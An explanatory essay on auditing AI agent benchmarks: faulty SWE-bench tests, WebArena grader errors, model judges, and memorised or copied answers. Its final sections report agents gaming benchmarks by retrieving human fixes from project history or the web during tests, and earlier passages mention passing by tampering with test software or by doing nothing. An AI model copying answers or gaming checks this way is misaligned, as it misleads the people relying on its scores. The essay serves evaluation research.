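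In one task from the software project Flipt, the original developers had written the operator "is not one of" so that it behaved exactly like "is one of", and their tests contained the same mistake. One test checks whether 3 "is not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4. The correct answer is true, but the test accepts only false. The developers later fixed the bug, but the old test remains in the benchmark, so an agent has to reproduce the bug to pass.

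Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE, measured errors per solution instead of per task. In May 2026 it drew 30 random tasks each from SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat reported that SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. For DeepSWE, the figures were 1.1% and 0.3%.

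Datacurve had an obvious interest in that comparison, and it used a model to judge which solutions were correct. Its 24% is a share of correct solutions, while OpenAI's 30% is a share of tasks, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, reviewers with different methods and interests all found that SWE-bench Pro often rejects good work, and that finding is much more reliable than any of the percentages.

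### Wrong patches that pass

Much of the earlier research on SWE-bench looked for false positives. It used older agents, so its percentages may not hold for current ones, but it shows clearly how a wrong patch can pass the tests.

In one example, sympy-22714, a SymPy user who created a two-dimensional point with automatic evaluation switched off got the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although the coordinates were the real numbers 1 and 2. With evaluation off, the function that extracts the imaginary part of a number returns an expression that Python treats as true even when the imaginary part is zero. The gold patch explicitly tests whether the imaginary part is zero. The agent CodeStory instead made SymPy skip the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation is off.

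CodeStory's patch removed the user's error message and passed the tests. But it also let people create points with imaginary coordinates, which the code's check was meant to prevent, and none of the selected tests covered that case.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) measured how often incorrect patches pass the benchmark's tests. They took the passing patches of three agents on SWE-bench Verified: CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. They began with a weakness in the grader, which runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. A patch can therefore pass even if it breaks something covered by another test file.

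The researchers ran all the available test files and looked for tests that the gold patch passed and the agent's patch failed. They discarded unreliable tests and differences that concerned only coding style. On average, 7.8% of the passing patches turned out to be wrong:

| Agent | Reported pass rate | Pass rate with all tests |
|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 55.6% |
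| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% |

This evidence is strong because the projects' own developers wrote the tests and the gold patch passes them. The fault is also easy to correct, since a benchmark's operators can run more of the tests they already have.

Even a project's full set of tests has gaps, so Wang and colleagues also built PatchDiff, a tool that searches for differences in behaviour between an agent's patch and the gold patch. It finds functions that lead to the changed code, shows a language model both patches, and has it write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It then runs each test 20 times with each patch to discard unreliable ones. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches, and the developers' full set of tests would have missed most of these.

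A difference in behaviour isn't necessarily an error, because two good solutions can treat an unusual input differently. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and found that 22 were certainly wrong and 4 were correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, even with the issue, the codebase and the gold patch available. The 29.6% figure therefore counts patches that may be wrong. Extrapolating from the 22 certain errors, they estimated that about 11% of passing patches were wrong, enough to inflate the pass rates by a little over six percentage points.

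The 51 undecided cases also limit how much a better grader could achieve. If the issue doesn't specify what the software should do, adding tests only enforces the test writer's interpretation.

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan and colleagues, 2024) gave a much higher figure. According to Gorinova and colleagues, it attributed 31.08% of passes to weak tests and found that the issue text gave away the solution in 32.67% of cases. Better tests wouldn't fix the second problem, which is a leak.

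Yu and colleagues addressed the gaps with UTBoost, a tool that generates additional tests for SWE-bench tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, report that it exposed tasks that agents had passed without a correct patch. These were 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 7.7% of those in SWE-bench Lite, another subset. They also report that these errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

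For someone choosing between agents, the effect on rankings may matter more than the inflation. Raising every agent's score by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged, but a few bad tests can make agents that score within a point or two of each other change places. Larger gaps are less likely to be reversed. The three agents that Wang and colleagues studied stayed in the same order when the researchers ran all the tests, and even when they removed every suspect patch.

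### Writing the tests from scratch

If borrowed tests cause the trouble, one remedy is to write new tests for the benchmark, as Datacurve did for the 113 tasks in *DeepSWE*. According to the dataset's description, these tests check the behaviour the task describes and accept any solution that behaves correctly, whatever names or structure it uses. A test that imported `get_annotation` when the task didn't mention that name would break this rule.

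Purpose-written tests can still be faulty. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran each task's reference solution against that task's tests. At first all 113 failed because Kim's machine lacked a required program. After Kim installed it, all but four passed. Those four failed again when Kim ran them one at a time. Kim couldn't tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests were unreliable, or the software they depend on had changed.

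This check cost less than a dollar and took less than an hour, and anyone can repeat it on a benchmark that publishes its solutions. It only catches tasks whose gold patch fails the tests, though. Pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 would both pass it, because their gold patches satisfy their tests. Finding faults like theirs requires writing a different correct solution and seeing whether it passes too.

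Datacurve's June 2026 revision, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), removed unreliable tests from some tasks and corrected for changes in the software they depend on. It also moved the tests into a fresh container, so that an agent can no longer pass by tampering with the testing software. Scores changed by less than four points for eight of the ten model configurations run on both versions. On the same tasks, one setting of GPT-5.5 gained 6 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 9.1. Some of this may be chance, but a maintenance update can change a score by as much as a new model might.

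Behaviour tests limit how open-ended a task can be. A test has to call the software and compare the result with something, so the task description must specify at least how to call it and what result to expect. A user who says only that the charts look wrong has specified neither. The description can leave the agent free to choose how to build a feature, but much less free to decide what the feature should do. DeepSWE also can't replace a repair benchmark, since 106 of its 113 tasks are feature requests and only 4 are bug fixes, according to *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*.

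Behaviour tests also don't measure code quality. Gorinova and colleagues point out that an agent can pass every test while damaging the codebase in ways a reviewer would immediately reject. They would like graders to also check whether patches follow general rules, such as reusing existing code instead of duplicating it.

### Asking what a maintainer would merge

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode around that broader standard. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the original 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as blockers, meaning they wouldn't merge a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch earns a weighted share of the criteria it meets. A score of 40% therefore doesn't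 mean that maintainers would merge 40% of the patches, and Lu and colleagues report a separate pass rate for that.

The grader runs ordinary tests and checks that the patch stays within limits on which files and how many lines it may change. It runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, since a test that passes before the fix doesn't detect the bug. It also uses a language model to judge the patch's style and design against written instructions.

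FrontierCode addresses the naming problem with a tool that uses a language model to adapt the tests, or sometimes the application code, to the agent's implementation. In a case like pylint-4551, the tool could replace `get_annotation` with whatever the agent had called its function. This allows strict testing of solutions that nobody anticipated, but the model can make mistakes, and an adaptation that goes too far could hide a real fault.

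The task writers also had to test their own graders. Each tried to get a bad solution accepted, then wrote a valid solution unlike the reference to see whether the grader would reject it. The second test could have exposed the flaw in the Pylint task.

One task shows what this standard adds and how strict it can be. The agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning message in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a multi-line warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the standard error stream. The output is identical, but the patch fails a blocker. If somebody later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, the first line of each multi-line warning would go somewhere different from the rest.

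That verdict is a false negative if the question is whether the agent writes working code, but it is correct if the question is whether this project would merge the patch. Another project's maintainers might have accepted it. Cognition's stricter grading in FrontierCode 2.0 includes more design requirements, so more of the result now depends on preferences that vary between projects.

The judging model needs checking as well. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers show how accurate the judge is, how consistent it is with itself and how often it agrees with people. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode makes fewer grading errors than its rivals, but they describe the result in two ways. In one place they report a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, and in another they report 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks. Misclassifications would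 also include false negatives.

Outsiders can't easily find out which is right. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models don't train on them, but this also prevents anyone else from running the reference solutions, as Kim did, or trying alternatives. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version of the benchmark "Not enough info".

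## Checking the grader and the websites in web-navigation tests

A repair benchmark can test an agent's code by running it. Most web tasks have no equivalent test, so the grader has to infer success from the reply, web address or changed page that the agent leaves behind. Any of these can be misleading. The websites can also break or change, which may make a task impossible to complete.

### Correct work that fails the check

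The simplest check compares the agent's reply with a stored string. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a WebArena run in which the agent had to find the single-book recommendations among the top ten posts about books. The agent correctly listed all five, but the grader marked its answer wrong.

Another WebArena task asks for the "full address" of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls. One agent replied with a sentence giving the street, town, county, state, postcode and country of Buffalo's airport. ServiceNow, a software company that publishes a corrected version of WebArena, uses this case to show that "full address" has no single right form. But its example of a well-formatted answer also includes Niagara Falls International Airport, which the agent had missed. A string comparison can't distinguish an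 incomplete answer like this one from a complete answer in unexpected words.

Checks on web addresses can pass runs that should fail. Suppose a user wants a figure from a report, and the agent opens the report but never gives the figure. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the original WebArena could pass this run because it checked only whether the agent had reached the right page. An agent that ran out of steps on that page could pass too.

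Page checks often look for an element, such as a price or a button, at a stored position in the page's code. If the page is redesigned, the element moves and the check marks correct work as wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work. The broken tasks lowered one leading open-source agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

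Sometimes a website stops the agent. In AssistantBench, agents answer questions using the open web. One agent was looking for a place to eat when the search engine DuckDuckGo returned an error. It tried Google and got a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that sites use to keep bots out. Dong and colleagues count this as a broken task, not a failure by the agent. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure skill at finding information. Someone deploying the agent might still count it as a failure, because their users wouldn't get an answer.

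### How many recorded failures are wrong

To find out how common such errors are, Dong and colleagues took 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently reviewed each run, including its screenshots, and labelled it a genuine failure, correct work that the grader had rejected, a broken task, or unclear.

Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause, plus 30 on which they had agreed. The final label was the one both groups chose or, if they disagreed, the one chosen by majority vote. The other 46 runs kept the label the models had agreed on.

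The benchmarks were wrong about 23 of the 150 failures, or 15.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%:

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

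WorkArena consists of office tasks in ServiceNow's business software, and its grader checks particular fields in the records. A field usually has one right value, which may explain why the reviewers found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, though that is too few runs to rule them out. The same method gives an interval for the rate of wrong verdicts of zero to about 14% for WorkArena and about 10% to 42% for WebArena.

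The labels are uncertain too. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.59 between the two human groups and only 0.19 to 0.32 between people and models. The 104 shared runs included every case on which the models had disagreed, so agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary sample. Even so, the share of wrong verdicts in those runs ranged from 7.7% by Claude's labels to 20.2% by one human group's. The audit is good evidence that graders often reject correct work, but weak evidence for any exact rate.

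Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude changed 13, and each found only about 60% as many wrongly rejected runs as it had with them. A benchmark that publishes only text logs is therefore hard for outsiders to audit.

The 15.3% is a share of failures, not of all tasks. An agent that passes 60% of a benchmark's tasks fails 40%, and reversing 15.3% of those failures would raise its score by about six points.

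Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed every failure in four sets of runs. WebArena-Lite has 165 WebArena tasks, and *WebATLAS* (2025) describes it as a quality-controlled subset. GPT-5.5 attempted all 165 tasks in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 actions and with or without written guidance on how to do the task. The harness kept a running record of the agent's progress in every setting.

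| Setting | Tasks passed by the grader | Tasks passed after review | Successes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions | 49 | 58 | 9 |
| 15 actions, with guidance | 49 | 61 | 12 |
| 25 actions | 43 | 57 | 14 |
| 25 actions, with guidance | 51 | 63 | 12 |

The reviewers reversed a verdict only if the recorded pages or the final answer showed that the agent had met the request. They accepted equivalent formats, harmless extra text, and a different order if the user hadn't specified one. They rejected half-finished forms and claims of success supported only by the agent's own notes. In one run that remained a failure, the agent had entered the dates for a sales report but never generated it.

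After review, the number of successes in the best setting rose from 51 to 63, or from 30.9% to 38.2%. Across the four settings, 8% to 11% of the failures the grader recorded were actually successes. For WebArena, this is better evidence than the five errors in 23 runs, although it covers only one model and one run per task. The best setting still had 102 failures, and in 32 of them the main problem was that the agent kept scrolling up and down without finding anything new.

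The errors also distorted comparisons. Without guidance, raising the limit from 15 to 25 actions reduced the agent's successes by six under the original grader, but by only one after review. A developer who relied on the original scores might have concluded that longer runs hurt the agent's performance, when much of the apparent drop came from grading errors. Either difference could also be due to chance, since the agent tried each task only once per setting.

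### Passes that the agent did not earn

Both audits reviewed only failures, so they could raise a score but never lower it. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) had experts judge 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks, including runs that had passed. The benchmarks' own rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. The experts also considered about 16% of all passed runs to be failures, and 21% of those on WebArena.

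The WebArena scores of four models from that study show how much this can matter:

| Model | Success rate according to experts | Success rate according to WebArena's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

Under the rules, Qwen2.5-VL scored about four points higher than GPT-4o, but the experts scored it nine points lower. All four models are old, but Gan and colleagues still used the original WebArena grader in 2026.

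Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist separates two requirements that these errors violate. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The CAPTCHA violates this requirement because a capable agent can still fail. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. Rejecting the correct list of books violates this requirement. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven and flaws in outcome validity in seven.

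Tau-bench tests how an agent handles customer-service requests. In the airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse these, and the grader checks that the booking database hasn't changed. An agent that returns an empty answer to every request doesn't change the database either, so it passes all the impossible tasks and scores 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

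Impossible tasks are still worth including, but the grader has to distinguish an agent that recognises the problem from one that does nothing. WebArena had the same weakness, since its judging model accepted an empty reply where the right answer was "N/A". Its string checks also ignored extra text, so an agent could pass by listing many possible answers. Zhu and colleagues estimate that such flaws inflated WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. Benchmark operators can easily check whether inaction earns credit by running an agent that does nothing and publishing its score.

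### What WebArena Verified repaired

*WebArena Verified* keeps the copied websites but replaces much of the grading. Its developers audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected faulty checks.

Agents must now report in a fixed format what kind of work they did, whether it succeeded, and any information they found. In one task, the agent must count a shop's successful orders for each month from January to May 2023. If it writes "Jan", "Feb" and "March", the grader converts them to full month names before comparing them with the stored answer. The airport task now asks for each airport's name, state and postcode instead of a "full address". For impossible tasks, the agent must choose a specific reason, such as "not found" or "permission denied", so an empty reply is no longer enough.

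The grader checks what the agent did by reading a record of the requests that the browser sent to the website. The grader no longer depends on where an element sits on a page, and anyone can regrade an old run without restarting the websites. The developers also removed the judging model. The new version reduced false negatives by about 11% on the one agent they report.

These repairs have drawbacks for anyone interested in open-ended requests. Users seldom say exactly which fields an answer should contain, so the clearer instructions make the test fairer but less like ordinary use. WebArena Verified's fixed toolset also restricts the grader as well as the agent, because the grader checks the record of a browser's requests. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) compares a browser agent with one that can call a website's programming interface directly. The network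 check requires a particular request from a browser, so it could fail the second agent even if that agent had done the job. The researchers had to build a common grader for both.

The WebArena Verified paper describes a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks, while ServiceNow's documentation describes one of 258, so a score on WebArena Verified Hard means little without the version.

### From copied sites to the live web

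Even with better grading, a few copied websites don't represent the whole web. *WebArena-Pro* extends the approach to 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications. The best agent tested, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0% of the tasks. Other benchmarks test agents on real websites.

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 popular websites, and tested six agents on it. At least two people judged every run from its actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four completed between 28% and 31%.

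These results were far below the scores that developers had reported on WebVoyager, which were close to 90% for Operator and for Browser Use, another of the six agents. Browser Use completed only 30.0% of Online-Mind2Web. It would be easy to blame the move to live websites, but WebVoyager uses live websites too. The drop must have other causes, and the two tests differ in several ways that could produce it:

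- *Difficulty.* Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that typed a query into Google and looked for the answer on a page it found. It completed 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of 100 from Online-Mind2Web.
- *Range of websites.* WebVoyager covers 15 sites, so a developer can more easily tune an agent to them.
- *Rules.* In the Online-Mind2Web study, agents started on a given website and had instructions not to use Google Search. This isolates skill at navigating a site, but a user wouldn't object if an agent found the right answer through Google.
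- *Grading.* People graded the Online-Mind2Web runs. Xue and colleagues note that the developers reported their own WebVoyager scores, and Browser Use's score came from WebVoyager's judging model. That model reads the agent's final reply and can believe false claims in it. When it judged Browser Use's runs on Online-Mind2Web, it agreed with people 71% to 79% of the time, depending on the underlying model.
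- *Wording and procedure.* Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, audited WebVoyager and found ambiguity in how its tasks are framed.

The comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed. Having people regrade the WebVoyager runs would isolate the effect of the grader, and allowing Google in Online-Mind2Web would isolate the effect of banning it.

Online-Mind2Web is also easier than the open web in one respect, because Xue and colleagues left out websites with strong bot protection. The score therefore doesn't measure how well agents handle tasks on those sites.

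### When a model judges the run

Human grading is slow, so Xue and colleagues also built an automatic judge, WebJudge. A language model lists the task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots, and decides from these and the agent's actions whether the run succeeded. With OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge's verdicts matched those of human graders on 85.7% of runs, and the agent success rates it produced differed from the human graders' by 3.8 percentage points on average.

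The success rates were closer than the agreement rate might suggest because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out. In *StructAgent* (2026), a similar judge disagreed with people on 21 of 150 runs. It wrongly passed 7 and wrongly failed 14, so its estimate of the success rate was only 4.7 points too low.

Errors don't always cancel so well, and they affect some agents more than others. WebJudge with o4-mini gave Claude Computer Use 3.7 a score nine points lower than people did. Scores also depend on which model WebJudge uses. It gave the same Operator runs 58.3% with o4-mini and 71.8% with GPT-4o.

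*WebRetriever* (2026) introduces a newer judge, NavEval, that also checks the requests a page sends, for instance to see whether the agent applied a search filter. It agreed with people on 97.0% of runs by three of the agents that Xue and colleagues had tested, compared with about 87% for WebJudge. NavEval used a newer language model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the method. The three agents failed about 70% of their tasks, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with people about 70% of the time. High agreement is therefore less impressive when the agents are weak.

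WebJudge also ignores the agent's final reply. Xue and colleagues left it out because some agents don't give one and because false statements in replies can mislead a judge. An agent can therefore visit the right pages, tell the user something untrue and still pass. *EVIDENT* (2026) reports an experiment on 45 Online-Mind2Web tasks in which agents visited the pages with the necessary evidence in 41.3% of cases. They both found the evidence and gave a final answer that stuck to it in only 34.8%.

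### Current scores on Online-Mind2Web

The scores from 2025 are now history. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, a 2026 collection of results from different sources, has these agents at the top:

| Agent | Reported score |
|---|---|
| Browser Use Cloud | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with its own computer-use tools | 93.0% |
| ABP with Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% |

Other sources give much lower figures. In October 2026, *HyWe* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 74.7% and GPT-5 at 57.7%. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* reports that the top score on a Princeton University leaderboard was 42.3%, for GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness. Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web* has stopped adding new models, so that figure is out of date as a measure of the best agents. But age doesn't explain all of the difference between sources, because the two scores for GPT-5 are more than 15 points apart.

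Steel.dev warns that scores depend heavily on whether people, WebJudge or a developer's own judge graded the runs. If WebJudge still makes mistakes on about one run in seven, it would misjudge about 43 of the 300 tasks, while scores of 93% and 97% differ by only 12 tasks. OSU NLP, the Ohio State University group that maintains the benchmark, keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic grading. Comparing scores within one leaderboard is safer than comparing them across a list that mixes grading methods.

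Rankings on one live test may not hold on another. In HyWe's figures, GPT-5.5 scores 17 points higher than GPT-5 on Online-Mind2Web but more than five points lower on WebVoyager.

### Repeatable copies or current websites

Operators can reset copied sites before each run, which makes comparisons easier to trust. But the copies stay the same, so a high score on a shop built in 2023 becomes weaker evidence about online shopping as real sites change their layouts, add pop-ups and introduce new bot checks.

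Even copies of websites can become hard to reproduce. *Web$hell* (2026) evaluated agents on only 789 of the 812 WebArena Verified tasks because the researchers couldn't download the Wikipedia collection that the other 23 needed.

Testing on live sites measures how well an agent handles the web as it is now, but the tasks expire. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the older Mind2Web dataset, 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. They promise to replace expired tasks in Online-Mind2Web with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from different dates may come from different tasks.

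Developers can also remove expired tasks. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 97.1% on WebVoyager with expired tasks removed, which left 590 of the original 643. If the other 53 had all counted as failures, the score would have been about 89%. Counting them that way would be unfair if nobody could complete them, but the difference shows how much a score can depend on which tasks remain.

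*WAREX* adds network faults, server errors and unexpected pop-ups to existing benchmarks, including WebArena. In its experiments, success rates fell significantly. This approach reproduces some of the live web's problems in a test that others can repeat, but only those the researchers thought to include.

Newer tests also use longer tasks. Dong and colleagues point to Odysseys, a 2026 benchmark whose tasks span several sites and whose grading measures progress against a list of criteria instead of giving a single pass or fail. Such tasks are closer to what a user might delegate, but websites are more likely to change or fail during a run, and the grader has more decisions to make.

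Copied sites with an audited grader are usually the better test for choosing between two versions of an agent. To decide whether an agent is ready for users, a team also needs to test it on live sites that resemble the ones its users visit. The team should run competing agents on the same days, publish the tasks it excluded, and save the screenshots and network records so that others can check the verdicts.

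## Checking for memorised or copied answers

An agent can already have the answer to a task, or an unfair head start on it, in three ways. Each distorts a claim about new requests differently:

- *Training.* The model met the task or its fix in its training data. A new request has no published fix to remember, so whatever the model gained from memory won't carry over. General familiarity with a popular library will, but only to requests about that library.
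- *Lookup.* The agent finds the fix during the test, on the web or in the repository's own history. This is often sensible in ordinary work, but it only helps when somebody has already solved the problem.
- *Tuning.* Developers adapt the model or the harness to the benchmark, for instance by training on similar tasks from the same projects. No answer has leaked, but the agent may do worse once the projects, the tools or the form of the request change.

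Researchers call the first two contamination.

### What models remember of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, comes from the web framework Django. Its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 named the parameter and guessed that Django had added it around version 4.1 or 4.2. Django's release notes list it under 4.1.

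A programmer who had read the release notes could have done the same, so this case shows that the model remembered Django's later history, but not necessarily the benchmark itself. Either way, the model passed a test it had little chance of passing from the description alone. OpenAI did not show that memory explains all 31 tasks. Together they account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score on the benchmark had risen in the previous six months.

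To look for memorisation more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's number, description, gold patch and tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. After each turn, a judging model rated how much new, task-specific information the questioned model's answer contained. If the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

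All three models reproduced details of some fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that one fix had changed, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's number, reproduced the changed lines and their line numbers. GPT-5.2 received a task's number and part of a sentence about Django making a needless database query when the username is missing. It named the right function and wrote the condition that the developer had added.

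OpenAI describes that last answer as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the condition in a different place. The human's code first checks whether the site stores the username under another name, such as an email address, and stops only if it finds nothing. GPT-5.2's code stops before checking, so it could reject people who log in by email. So a model that has clearly memorised a fix may still not reproduce it exactly.

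OpenAI published examples but didn't report how common they were. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate. Human experts revealed each task description to a model piece by piece and recorded whether its answers contained details it hadn't yet been shown. For every model tested, more than 65% of the tasks produced clear evidence of a leak, and in more than 18% the model recalled parts of the patch or the tests. The 65% includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows Django well might guess.

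In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, a 2025 study, Liang and colleagues asked models to name the file containing a bug from the issue text alone, without seeing the repository. The models did better on projects in SWE-bench than on other projects. This suggests they were familiar with those projects, but a model could know which file contains Django's login code without having seen the fix for a bug in it.

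### Whether memory produced the passes

A model that can recall a two-line fix when asked didn't necessarily pass the task from memory, since it might also have worked the fix out from the code. OpenAI says it found evidence that models are more likely to succeed on problems they saw in training, but it doesn't estimate by how much.

Chen and colleagues came closer to an estimate by making familiar repositories look unfamiliar. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files, functions and classes, changed the order of definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. Tests confirmed that the reordered and rewritten code still worked as before and still contained the bug. The agents then attempted the original and disguised versions in the same harness:

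| Model | Original repository | Disguised repository |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, which may be why its score fell the most. For the other three models, rewording the issue made little difference, while renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. The agents also put much more effort into navigating the disguised repositories. In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one, and submitted the same patch both times.

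Because odd names could make code harder for anyone to understand, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model passed 17.27% of them with or without the disguise, so the new names didn't seem to make the tasks harder. This is the right control, but it is small, covering one model and 19 passes. If the disguise had reduced the model's passes by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have lost only four or five, and chance could hide a loss of that size.

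The experiment also can't distinguish memorisation of a particular fix from general familiarity with Django, because the disguise removes both advantages. The difference matters to a buyer whose own software uses Django, since only general familiarity would help with new requests.

Adding new tasks from the same projects would distinguish remembering specific fixes from knowing the project. Researchers could take Django issues from before and after a model's training, match them for difficulty, and test the model on each issue in original and disguised form. If the disguise lowered scores only on the old issues, the model was probably remembering fixes. If it lowered scores equally on both, the model was relying on its knowledge of Django. If it also lowered scores on new issues from obscure projects, the disguise itself was making the tasks harder.

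### Copying the fix during the test

OpenAI also ran its probe on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases of memorisation. No model reproduced a complete gold patch. But the probe tests only what a model remembers, and on SWE-bench Pro an agent with a command line could often find the fix without remembering it. According to VentureBeat's account of Datacurve's audit, the test containers included each project's full history, with the human solution in it.

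AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, summarises a talk that reported how often agents tried to recover fixes from that history. The rates were 25% for Claude Opus 4.6, 18% for Claude Opus 4.7, about 1% for Gemini models and zero for GPT models. These are attempts, not successful copies, and the talk gave no exact denominators.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured the effect on scores. Jain works at Cursor, which sells a coding agent. An auditing agent read all 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting and judged, without knowing which had passed, whether each had retrieved the known answer. Claude had found the fix on the public web in 57% of the runs and had searched the project's history in 9%. Of the runs that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

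Cursor then removed the history, blocked almost all network access, and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a large drop but much smaller than one might expect from the 63%. The agent had copied about 400 fixes, yet it passed only about 100 fewer tasks when it could no longer look them up. Apparently it could either solve most of the tasks whose fixes it had copied or remember those fixes from training, which these restrictions can't prevent. The network block may also have removed legitimate help, such as online documentation.

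Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in the same comparison, even though it had the highest rate of attempts reported in the conference talk. The two sets of runs may have used different harnesses and prompts, and Jain found that telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to treat the number of attempts as a measure of inflation.

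Looking up answers can also change which agent seems better. On SWE-bench Multilingual with open access, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, scored 79.2% and Opus 4.6 scored 76.3%. With restricted access, Composer 2.5 fell to 71.6%, while Opus 4.6 barely changed, at 76.1%. Cursor has a commercial interest in criticising public benchmarks because it runs a private one, but it also reported that its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, at 20.7 points.

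Copying can begin during training. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe how a model in training at their company, Poolside, jumped by 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%, enough to top the leaderboard. The team was suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, and it found that the test environments still contained the projects' later history.

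Some testers have since moved away from SWE-bench Pro. The independent tester Artificial Analysis launched its index in May 2026 with a version of SWE-bench Pro, then replaced it with DeepSWE in June, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. The timing fits the reports of copying, but the version history doesn't include a reason for the change. Artificial Analysis also replaced DeepSWE in October.

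### Closing off the answers

The most direct remedy is to remove the answer from the agent's environment, as Epoch AI does on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hides the repository's history and blocks GitHub's addresses. CAIS warns in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that stronger models may find other ways to get the answers, and that other copies of the benchmark may lack these protections. Two published scores on SWE-bench Pro may therefore come from tests that gave agents very different access to the answers.

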